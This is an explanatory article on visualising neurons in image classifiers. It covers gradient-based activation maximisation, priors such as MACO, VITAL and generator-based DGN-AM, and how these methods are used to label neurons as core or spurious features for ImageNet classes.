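# Visualising neurons with generative models, and labelling them as core or spurious

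## What a neuron in an image classifier is, and what core and spurious mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "fiddler crab" or "band aid". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long chain of arithmetic to the image, using constants learned from labelled photographs. This produces thousands of intermediate numbers. Each unit that produces one of them is a neuron, and that number is its activation for the image. Some activations rise and fall with things a person can name, such as sand, fur or the head of a duck. Since 2009 researchers have studied single neurons by making images that push the activation as high as possible. Since about 2021 they have also used such images to judge whether a neuron responds to the object that a class names or to something else that tends to appear with it.

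The judgement matters because a classifier can do well on test photographs for the wrong reason. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) cites a network that learned to tell camels from cows partly by the green pasture around the cows, and that failed on cows standing on a beach. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs that based its predictions on text markers in the images.

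Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects. Each class has about 1,300 training photographs and 50 test photographs. Every photograph is labelled with its class, and many also have a box drawn around the object, but classifiers are usually trained on the class labels alone. The network is therefore not given any information about which part of a picture is the crab and which is the beach, and Singla and colleagues see this as one source of the problem.

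### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the list has 150,528 entries. In a convolutional network such as the widely used ResNet-50, each layer slides small filters over the grids of numbers from the layer before and produces new grids. Later layers produce more grids, each with fewer values. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 values and averages each grid to get 2,048 numbers, called the last-layer activations.

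The usual view is that early layers tend to respond to corners and edges, and the last layer to things with names. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) give this as their reason for studying the last layer in *DiG-IN*. Researchers studying core and spurious features also concentrate on the last layer, and often call its neurons "neural features".

For every class the network holds one weight per last-layer neuron, plus a constant. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write out the calculation, which in plain notation is:

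class score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b

Here each a is an activation, each w is the class's weight for that neuron, and b is the constant. The class score, or logit, can be any number, positive or negative. The classifier converts the scores to probabilities using softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the sum of these powers over all classes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the scores as evidence for each class and the probabilities as what follows from the evidence. A class can therefore become more probable without gaining evidence if the scores of other classes fall.

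A toy network with three neurons, three classes and invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The photograph shows a fiddler crab on a beach, and the neurons respond to claws, sand and fur.

| | Claw neuron | Sand neuron | Fur neuron | Constant | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | | |
| "fiddler crab" | 1.5 × 2.0 = 3.0 | 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 | −1.0 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
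| "rock crab" | 1.6 × 2.0 = 3.2 | 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 | −1.0 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| "sandbar" | −0.9 × 2.0 = −1.8 | 1.5 × 3.0 = 4.5 | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities of 82, 11 and 7 per cent, and the classifier predicts "fiddler crab". If the same crab is on bare ground, and the sand neuron's activation drops to zero while the other two neurons' activations stay the same, the scores become 2.6, 2.7 and −2.0. The classifier now predicts "rock crab", with a probability of 52 per cent against 47 per cent for "fiddler crab", although the animal has not changed.

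A neuron's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight, so a highly active neuron can still contribute little. The sand neuron, for example, has the highest activation of the three but adds almost nothing to "rock crab". Singla and Feizi use this product to measure importance. They average a neuron's activation over the training photographs that the network assigns to a class, multiply the average by the class's weight for that neuron, and keep the five neurons with the highest results.

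### What a gradient gives

For any pixel value, calculus gives the rate at which a chosen neuron's activation would change if that value rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. If the rate for a pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by 5 adds roughly 0.1 to the activation. The gradient is the list of these rates, one for each of the 150,528 pixel values, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

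Adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image raises the activation faster than any other change of the same overall size. The gradient is accurate only near the image it was computed for, so each step needs a new one. Repeating these steps gradually moves the image towards one that activates the neuron strongly. Olah and colleagues point out that the same procedure works for other targets, including a class score.

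### Core and spurious features

Singla and Feizi define core features as visual features that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those likely to occur with the object without being part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature for band aids because they often appear in photographs of band aids but aren't part of them. Sand is a spurious feature for fiddler crabs, which often appear on it. Augustin and colleagues identified sand as what one neuron responds to, and *Salient ImageNet* lists that neuron as spurious for "fiddler crab".

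In their first trials with crowd workers, Singla and Feizi described a spurious attribute as one that could disappear from the picture without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for "dog", since a dog is still recognisable when its legs are out of sight. Singla and Feizi changed the test to whether the attribute is part of the object, which makes limbs core, so a feature can be core without being necessary for recognition.

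*Salient ImageNet* also sketches a formal definition with three random variables: the label L, the core attributes C and the spurious attributes S. L and S are independent given C, or P(L | C, S) = P(L | C), so once the core attributes are known, the spurious ones give no further information about the label. Singla and Feizi call this definition incomplete because it leaves out other factors that might link the variables.

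The formula implies that spurious attributes can carry real information when the core attributes are not visible, so "spurious" does not mean "misleading". Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the flame, a spurious feature, leads the classifier to the right answer. In another photograph, the classifier labels a fireboat as an airship, apparently because of a cloudy sky. To see which case is more common, they compared photographs wrongly and correctly assigned to each class. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs had higher spurious activations and lower core activations, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed.

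Groups also use "spurious" differently. Neuhaus and colleagues call a bird feeder correlated with "hummingbird" if it often appears with the bird. They call it spurious only if the classifier has also picked up the feeder as a feature. If the feeder alone is enough to make the classifier answer "hummingbird", they call it a harmful spurious feature. Singla and Feizi's definition refers only to the object and its surroundings, so a feature can be spurious for a class even if no classifier uses it.

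Under either usage, a neuron is core or spurious only with respect to a particular class. In the toy table, the sand neuron is spurious for "fiddler crab" and core for "sandbar", although its activation is 3.0 in both rows. Real networks have many such neurons. Singla and colleagues describe one that probably responds to mountains and is spurious for the classes Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for mountains, valley and volcano. Neuhaus and colleagues observe that some sharing is to be expected with 2,048 neurons and 1,000 classes. Because neurons are shared, the crowd workers who covered all of ImageNet labelled neuron-class pairs, and found 630 of the 5,000 pairs to be spurious.

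### Three questions that often run together

A sentence such as "this neuron is a spurious sand detector for fiddler crab" contains up to three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

What a neuron responds to depends only on the network, and it may include several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show a neuron in a middle layer that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. They infer that single neurons are not necessarily the right units of meaning. Before labelling a neuron like that as core or spurious, one would have to choose which of its subjects to judge.

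Whether a feature is part of a class depends on what people mean by the class name, so no measurement on the network can settle it. Sand is clearly not part of a crab. The case of water jets and fireboats is less clear. Neuhaus and colleagues count the jet as spurious, even though a fireboat's purpose is to spray water.

Whether the feature a neuron detects affects the classifier's decision depends on the neuron's weight, the other neurons and the scores of rival classes. The direct way to find out is to change that feature in the picture and watch the output. Singla and Feizi tested this on photographs of drakes (male ducks). For each neuron, they took the 65 drake photographs with the highest activation, added random noise to the regions where the neuron was most active, and checked whether a standard ResNet-50 still recognised the class. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 95 per cent.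 Noise on parts of the bird reduced accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, while noise on the regions for two spurious neurons, which included water, reduced it by 41.5 and 46.2 points.

In that comparison, the spurious regions received more total noise than the parts of the bird, so Singla and Feizi repeated the test with stronger noise on the bird to make the totals roughly equal. The loss rose to between 8 and 17 points, still far below 41.

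Neuron 925, one of the two spurious neurons, is also labelled spurious for several other animals that live in or near water. The label doesn't measure how much the model depends on the neuron's regions, and that dependence varies widely among these classes. When noise covered the regions, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 27 fewer of the 65 drakes and 18 fewer of the 65 hippopotamuses, but only three fewer black swans, two fewer red-breasted mergansers and two fewer American coots.

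The noise test measures how much the standard network depends on a region of the picture, not how much it depends on neuron 925, because the labelled neurons belong to a different network. That network is adversarially robust, meaning it was trained to resist small worst-case changes to its input. Augustin and colleagues tested a neuron more directly, using photographs of fiddler crabs. They edited the photographs to raise or lower the sand neuron's activation while keeping the crab nearly the same, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically.

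### Top activating images

The simplest way to inspect a neuron is to run a whole dataset through the network, record the neuron's activation for each photograph, and look at the photographs with the highest values, called its top activating images. Singla and Feizi used five per neuron, drawn from the photographs that the network had assigned to the class in question. The method takes little computation and the images are real. One can also look at photographs from the middle of the activation range, which Olah and colleagues consider an advantage over images made from scratch, because those generally show only the extreme.

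The weakness is that a photograph contains many things. In one set from *Salient ImageNet*, the photographs all show ground, water and sky, and any of the three could raise the activation. A heatmap, which marks the regions of the image that contribute most to the activation, highlights the ground. In another example the heatmap does not help, because it covers both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Singla and Feizi concluded that the neuron responds to the wires only after they altered the photograph to increase the activation and saw what grew stronger.

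Drawing all the pictures from one class makes the ambiguity worse. Every top image for "fiddler crab" is likely to show a crab, so the crab always seems a possible cause of the activation, even if the neuron would activate just as strongly on an empty beach. A single object can also be ambiguous. *Feature Visualization* shows top activating images beside synthetic ones for several neurons and raises the question of what each neuron detects, such as baseballs or stripes, or clouds or fluffiness. Augustin and colleagues similarly complain that the most activating training images for last-layer neurons usually differ in many respects at once.

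More photographs help show what a neuron responds to only if some of them contain one candidate feature without the other. A hundred photographs of crabs on sand are no more informative than five, and a dataset may have few photographs of beaches without crabs, or of crabs away from beaches. Generating an image by following the neuron's gradient avoids this problem in principle, because if only the sand raises the activation, adding a crab does not raise it further.

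## 2009 to 2017: optimising pixels, and why the result is often noise

Following a neuron's gradient should add only things that raise its activation to an image, but the result is often fine-grained noise that activates the neuron very strongly and has no recognisable content. Much of the research since 2009 has tried to explain why this happens and to produce readable images instead.

### One update, step by step

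Activation maximisation keeps the trained network fixed and changes the image. Starting from an image x, often random noise, the computer repeats one update:

new x = x + η × (gradient of the activation at x)

Here η is the step size, which the researcher chooses. After a backward pass gives the gradient, the computer multiplies each entry by η and adds the result to the matching pixel value. Suppose η is 0.5 and a pixel's red value is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gradient entry for that value is 0.02, the new value is 0.41. The other 150,527 values change in the same step. The computer repeats this for a fixed number of steps, or until the activation has almost stopped rising. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of these methods, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out that training a network is similar, except that it changes the weights instead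 of the images.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method. Erhan and colleagues trained their networks without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. They then searched for the image that most activated a neuron, among images with a fixed norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). Some such limit is necessary because a neuron that only adds up weighted pixels responds twice as strongly when all the pixel values double, so its activation has no maximum. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset.

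Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting images for each neuron, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, since a third-layer neuron's activation could have had many separate peaks. Some of the patterns for digits looked like digits, and some of those for photographs showed corners. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the runs no longer ended in the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked because their small images were simple, and doubted that it would produce such a simple picture of a neuron with larger images.

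Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and looked for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their network received photographs with the average training image subtracted, so they started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end. They also tried maximising the class's probability instead of its score, and found the pictures less clear. The pictures made from the score contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces and cup handles, and often showed several aspects of a class at once.

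### Why invisible changes add up

The search can raise a neuron's activation and still give a useless picture, as a simple example shows. Suppose the activation is a weighted sum of all 150,528 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the signs form no visible pattern. The gradient is then just the list of weights, so one update with η = 1 moves every input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation. Each input adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the activation, and together they add 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is too small to see.

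An increase of 15 is very large for this neuron. In a photograph whose pixel values typically differ from the average by 0.25, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pixel values, so the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. Their sum is about 0.01 × 0.25 × √150,528, or roughly 1, in either direction. The invisible change therefore has about 15 times the effect of the whole photograph. If the neuron were a class score and the other scores stayed the same, an increase of 15 would multiply the odds of the class by e¹⁵, which is more than three million.

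The effect comes from the number of inputs. When every input moves in the helpful direction, the total gain grows in proportion to their number, while the sum of unrelated contributions grows only with its square root. In a grey patch of 12 by 12 pixels, the same change of 0.01 would add only 0.014.

Real networks are not linear, but the calculation still holds approximately for small changes to the image. Simonyan and colleagues write the class score near a given image as approximately w·I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at that image. This has the same form as the simple neuron, although the entries of a real gradient vary in size and have some structure. How far the image can change before the approximation fails depends on the network.

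Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise often produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but receives a different label. In a 2013 example, a small change to a photograph of a school bus made the network label it "ostrich".

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a classifier can assign high confidence to images that do not look like anything. They used gradient ascent to produce mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet, a widely used ImageNet classifier, assigned to a class with 99.99 per cent confidence. They also produced such images without gradients, using an evolutionary process that made random changes and kept those that raised the classifier's confidence. When the process changed individual pixels, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59 per cent after 20,000 rounds,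 although images for 45 classes reached at least 99 per cent. When it changed a formula that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

Some of these images contained features of the class they were meant to show. One for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated a motif, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Some images also got the same top label from a second network that had not been used to make them. This happened for about 64 per cent of images when the two networks differed only in their random starting weights, and for about 20 per cent when they had different designs.

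Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to a classifier learning p(y | x), the probability of a class y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability of seeing that image at all. The classifier has to estimate p(y | x) for every possible image, including those unlike any photograph, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy. They cite Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who attribute such large regions of high confidence to local linearity combined with a large number of inputs.

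### Where the fine grain comes from

A small change can have a large effect because there are many inputs, but that does not explain why the resulting patterns are so often fine-grained. In the linear example, the pattern is fine-grained because the weights are fine-grained.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) tentatively suggests that the noise comes from an imbalance in the first layer. Photographs contain much more contrast in broad areas of light and dark than in fine detail. In the networks they measured, the five first-layer filters for the broadest edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five filters for the finest edges. For a neuron in the next layer to use both, it may need larger weights on the fine filters. The backward pass multiplies by these weights, so the gradient would contain too much fine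 detail.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues link the noise to the steps at which a network shrinks its grids of numbers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient during the backward pass. They add that nobody fully understands the noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) mention in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that networks may classify photographs partly by fine patterns that people do not notice. If so, some of the "noise" would be a real part of what the neuron detects, and removing it would make the picture easier to read but less complete.

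### The hand-made remedies

Between 2013 and 2017, researchers tried many ways to keep the search from producing noise. The simplest is the size penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used. Yosinski and colleagues applied it by shrinking all pixel values slightly after each step, and found that this stopped a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. It does little against faint noise spread over the whole image. For the linear neuron with weights w, the image that maximises w·x − λ‖x‖² is w/(2λ), so a stronger penalty gives the same noise at lower contrast.

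Total variation, which Olah and colleagues credit to Mahendran and Vedaldi, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences. The table compares the two penalties for the invisible noise from the example and for a plain picture that is dark on the left (0.25 below the average) and light on the right (0.25 above it).

| | Invisible noise | Dark and light halves |
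|---|---|---|
| Change in the linear neuron's activation | +15 | about 1, up or down |
| Sum of squared values (size penalty) | 15 | 9,408 |
| Sum of neighbour differences (total variation) | about 3,000 | 336 |

The size penalty is more than 600 times higher for the plain picture than for the noise. Total variation works better because it is about nine times higher for the noise. But it also penalises the edge in the middle of the plain picture, and a photograph has many edges.

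Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. The Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns that add up to it, from broad changes in brightness to stripes one pixel wide. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its contrast, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Blurring weakens the fine waves most. Olah and colleagues note that this amounts to a penalty on each wave's magnitude that grows with the wave's fineness. Like total variation, blurring removes real edges along with the noise.

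Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring and shrinking with two further remedies, which zeroed pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. The zeroing was meant to leave only the main object on an empty background. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four after looking at the pictures. The combination behind most of their published images used slight shrinking, a blur every fourth step and no zeroing. Because they chose settings that produced recognisable pictures, the fact that the pictures are recognisable is weaker evidence about what the neurons detect.

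Random shifts move the image by a few pixels before each step, so only patterns that still activate the neuron after moving can build up. If the invisible noise in the example moves by one pixel, about half of its values line up with weights of the wrong sign, and its effect typically falls from 15 to about 0.04. Real convolutional networks tolerate shifts better than this neuron does, because they apply the same filters everywhere. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

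Olah and colleagues also made the search adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. They rescaled these strengths so that broad and fine waves have equal energy in typical photographs, which means a step of a given size alters the broad waves more than the fine ones. The change does not move the peaks of the activation, but it can affect which peak the search reaches in the 2,560 steps they allowed. They could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. It still seemed to reduce the noise with all other remedies switched off.

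None of these remedies gives an image a sensible overall layout. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues observe that the remedies match only the local properties of photographs, and that a picture for "bell pepper" may show pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. Adding another piece easily raises the score, but a search that changes pixels one by one has no simple way to assemble a whole pepper. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the same three researchers reduced the duplicates by restricting part of the search to the centre of the image. The single centred object in such a picture results partly from that restriction, so it is not evidence that the neuron responds only to whole objects.

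### Every penalty is a prior

Each penalty amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. Let s(x) be the activation or class score to be maximised, R(x) the penalty and λ its strength. Define a probability density over images:

p(x) = exp(s(x) − λR(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. It is finite if, for example, pixel values stay within a fixed range. Taking the logarithm gives

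log p(x) = s(x) − λR(x) − log Z

Because the last term is the same for every image and the logarithm is an increasing function, the image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises p(x). The density is proportional to the product of two factors, exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). Only the first depends on the network. The second is a prior, which describes how plausible each image is before the network is taken into account.

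Written this way, the penalties are priors over images, and none of them contains information about what objects such as crabs or peppers look like. The size penalty corresponds to the prior exp(−λ‖x‖²), under which each pixel value independently follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(2λ). Images drawn from this prior look like television static, which helps explain why the penalty fails to remove static. The total variation prior favours images in which most neighbouring pixels are similar. With no penalty, every array of pixel values is equally plausible, and nearly all such arrays also look like static.

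If s(x) is the logarithm of the class probability p(y | x), then by Bayes' rule the peak of the density is the most probable image given the class, under the chosen prior. A neuron's activation is not a log-probability, so this interpretation does not apply to it. The density is then only a construction, and the researcher has to choose λ, which sets the trade-off between activation and plausibility. The derivation also concerns only the peak of the density, which may not resemble a typical sample from it, as later work on diffusion models shows.

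Random shifts replace s(x) with its average over many moved copies of the image. Working with waves instead of pixels changes the path the search takes but not the formula being maximised. Neither adds an explicit penalty, but both influence which image comes out, so a picture made without such a penalty still depends on assumptions.

A weak prior has one advantage for judging whether a neuron is core or spurious. It contains no information about objects, so any claw or patch of sand in the picture must come from the classifier. A stronger prior can add things that merely tend to occur together in photographs. Olah and colleagues place all the methods on a scale from no prior, which gives adversarial examples, to real photographs, which bring back the misleading correlations that the search was meant to avoid. Yosinski and colleagues thought that earlier priors had been too weak and proposed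 learning one from data. Researchers did this in 2016 and 2017 by searching inside a trained image generator.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Researchers kept working on hand-made priors, partly because learned ones make it hard to tell the classifier's contribution from the generator's. By 2023 the older remedies were failing on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the wave-based method of Olah and colleagues to make pictures for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image instead of sliding filters over it. The pictures had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs have. The team had not seen this in older networks, and adding more random transformations did not help.

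Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases. The search can therefore move the light and dark bands, but it cannot make the fine ones stronger. Fel and colleagues left the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. In the derivation, the prior is zero for any image with other magnitudes, so there is no λ to choose. At each step, MACO also adds a little random noise and feeds the network a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average.

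To test whether the pictures depended on quirks of one network, Fel and colleagues showed them to six others. The other networks assigned 82 to 97 per cent of the pictures made from a ResNet to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the older wave-based method. For the same ResNet, the score on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, where lower is better, fell slightly, from 318 with the older method to 313. All these scores are for pictures of classes, not of single neurons inside the network.

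Fel and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a vision transformer. The full version reached a class score of 5.12. Removing the random crops and the mask that hides unimportant areas raised the score to 8.18, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7. Over the same changes, the distance from real photographs grew from 211 to 324.5. More realistic pictures had lower scores, as one would expect if the highest scores lie away from photographs.

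The constraint may also hide spurious features. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing one may require an image whose wave magnitudes differ from those of a typical photograph. For example, if a neuron responds to a fine wire mesh, a method that fixes the strength of fine waves may not be able to draw the mesh clearly.

MACO is still used, with mixed results for groups of neurons. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) take the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction and use MACO to draw an image that activates them together. The classifier gave the intended class to 92 per cent of these images for a ResNet-50, but to 11 per cent for a vision transformer. They then replaced the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations so that only a few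 features are active at once. This raised the transformer's figure to 99 per cent and lowered the ResNet-50's to 83 per cent. Since the image method stayed the same, the failure on the transformer seems to come largely from using single neurons as targets.

### VITAL: matching photographs instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations inside the network are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of searching for the highest activation. This rules out a picture full of repeated crab claws, because it activates a claw detector in more places than a real photograph would. The reference images are random photographs of the class when visualising a class, and the patches of training photographs that most activate the neuron when visualising a neuron inside the network.

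For each grid of activations in a few chosen layers, the method sorts the generated image's values from lowest to highest. It does the same for each reference image and averages the sorted reference lists into one. It then follows the gradient that reduces the squared differences between the two lists, position by position. Suppose a grid has four values, and the averaged reference list is 0, 0, 1, 5, meaning that one place in the picture contains the pattern. A generated image with the values 5, 4, 0, 5 has the sorted list 0, 4, 5, 5. The differences are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so the average squared difference is 8, and the search will reduce it by removing the extra copies of the pattern. Because sorting discards where each value lies in the image, the method has little control over layout. Görgün and colleagues report that all the methods they tried, including their own, have difficulty with complex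 spatial arrangements.

Matching photographs has the same problem as using top activating images. If most of the references show an animal on grass, the picture will tend to include grass, whether or not the neuron responds to it. To address this, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron. In their example, the target neuron detects ears, and one earlier grid is highly active on the background but has almost no relevance, so the background drops out. Whether the grass appears therefore depends on how accurate the relevance estimates are. For their main pictures of classes, they match the activations without this weighting, so those pictures are poor evidence on whether a background is core or spurious for the classifier.

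The method also keeps two of the oldest remedies, total variation and the size penalty, to clean up small artefacts. Generating a picture for a class takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. A picture for a neuron inside the network takes two to three minutes.

### An optimised face against a photograph of a face

A recent study of a different kind of network shows how far the peak can lie from photographs. TRIBE v2, a model from Meta, predicts the activity that a brain scanner would record while a person watches a video. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, searched for still images that maximise the predicted activity of particular brain regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. They avoided learned generators because a generator that draws faces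 well could produce a face even if the model's prediction did not depend on one.

The search adjusted waves in a coarse grey image of 64 by 64 values, with a mild penalty on their strength. It also subtracted the average predicted activity in the rest of the cortex, so that an image could not score well by activating everything. All five runs for the face area produced eyes, noses or other parts of faces. The best optimised image had a predicted activity of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. A line drawing of a face had 0.039 and random noise had −0.020. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing, and all the figures are the model's predictions, not measurements from a brain.

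When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the predicted activity hardly changed, at 0.343, but a layer of fine texture appeared over the face. They interpret the texture as an adversarial way of raising the activity, made possible by the extra freedom in the search. The image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like of the five, and they recommend choosing representative images by eye. That gives clearer pictures, but the choice then depends on what the viewer expects to see. For a region known to respond to scenes and buildings, the runs consistently produced parallel straight lines, but they declined to say that the lines depict buildings.

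## 2016 to 2017: searching inside a trained image generator

Bladon and Bent avoided learned generators, but other researchers had been using them for activation maximisation since 2016, hoping to produce pictures with whole objects and natural colours. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, called deep generator network activation maximisation (DGN-AM).

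A generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. DGN-AM searches by changing the code's 4,096 numbers, so it can find only images that the generator can produce. Because the generator was trained on photographs, it is a prior that contains information about what crabs and peppers look like.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a picture made from scratch for "lawn mower" is stronger evidence that the neuron responds to grass than a photograph of a mower on a lawn. The same inference could support labelling the neuron as spurious, but it is sound only if the grass comes from the classifier and not from the generator.

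### How the generator learns to draw

The generator comes from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016). Dosovitskiy and Brox wanted to know how much information about a photograph remains in the later layers of a classifier, so they ran ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 activations of its sixth layer. They then trained the generator to reconstruct each photograph from these activations. The generator converts the activations into a 4 by 4 grid, then doubles the grid's width and height six times to produce an image of 256 by 256 pixels.

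For a photograph x with code y, training adjusts the generator G to reduce this loss:

α‖G(y) − x‖² + β‖C(G(y)) − C(x)‖² − γ log D(G(y))

The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each term. The first term compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares the activations, C, that the images produce in an earlier layer of AlexNet. These activations change little when a detail moves slightly. The third, adversarial term uses the discriminator, D, a network trained alongside the generator that outputs the probability that an image is a real photograph. If D gives a generated image a probability of 0.1, −log D is 2.3, and at 0.5 it is 0.7. The generator therefore lowers its loss by producing images that D rates as more likely to be real photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2014.

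Pixel differences are a poor measure of how similar two images look. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes. If black is 0 and white is 1, shifting the pattern by one stripe gives every pixel a squared error of 1, while a plain grey image has an error of only 0.25 per pixel. A generator trained on pixel differences alone produced blurred images, because it averaged over all the places where a detail might have been. Training without the discriminator produced very noisy images, because many unnatural images produce almost the same activations as a given photograph. Training with the discriminator and the pixel term, but without comparing activations, produced sharp images of the wrong objects, because the discriminator tests only whether an image looks natural, not whether it matches the photograph.

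### Searching for a code

Once the generator is trained, both it and the classifier stay fixed. For a neuron with activation a, DGN-AM looks for the code y that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the norm of the code and λ is 0.005. At each step, the computer draws the picture for the current code and runs it through the classifier. A backward pass through both networks gives the rate at which the activation changes with each of the 4,096 numbers, and the computer moves the code a little in that direction.

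The method also keeps every number in the code between 0 and 3σ, where σ is that number's standard deviation over the codes of real photographs. The lower limit is 0 because activations in this layer are never negative. Nguyen and colleagues found that these limits improved the pictures substantially. They chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random combinations and keeping the one that produced the best-looking pictures. The clarity of the pictures is therefore partly a result of selection, as it was with the earlier hand-made remedies. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable the picture was.

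The images also depend on which layer supplies the code. Generators trained on AlexNet's third and fifth layers tended to repeat the same fragment, while those trained on the sixth and seventh drew coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in an earlier layer describes only a small part of the image, so the search has to adjust the parts separately, and no single number controls how many robins appear.

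Noise is hard for the search to produce because few changes to the code create it. To get the gradient for a number in the code, the chain rule multiplies the gradient for each pixel value by the rate at which that number changes the pixel value, then adds the products. A fine-grained pattern in the pixel gradient therefore affects the search only to the extent that changing the code can produce that pattern in the image.

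The linear neuron whose activation rose by 15 after an invisible change gives a rough idea of the effect. If the image could move in only 4,096 directions, all unrelated to the neuron's weights, a change of the same overall size could raise the activation by at most 15 × √(4,096 / 150,528), or about 2.5. In a real generator, most of these directions also change visible features such as shapes and colours, so a large gain usually comes with a visible change.

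### Tests on other neurons and networks

Nguyen and colleagues first made pictures for output neurons, whose activations are the class scores, in a close variant of AlexNet. Many of the pictures showed a single recognisable object, such as a table lamp. They also looked for the most similar training photographs of the same class, comparing both pixels and activations, and found no evidence that the generator was copying its training data.

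For hidden neurons, which lie between the input and the output, DGN-AM's pictures often agreed with those from an older method based on hand-made priors. DGN-AM's pictures had more realistic colours and textures, but showed the faces of people and animals badly. In a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of place, the pictures usually led to the same description of a neuron as photographs in which another team had marked the regions that activated it. For a neuron that the marked photographs identified with television screens, DGN-AM also produced pictures of people on television.

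The generator was trained only on ImageNet, yet it produced convincing pictures for the network trained on places. Pictures for a network that classifies human actions in video frames were less sharp. The results also got worse as the classifier's design became less like AlexNet's, and ResNet-50 is less like AlexNet than GoogLeNet is. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the mismatch in design or to the gradient deteriorating in deeper networks. This is a practical limitation for judging core and spurious features, since much of that research uses ResNet-50.

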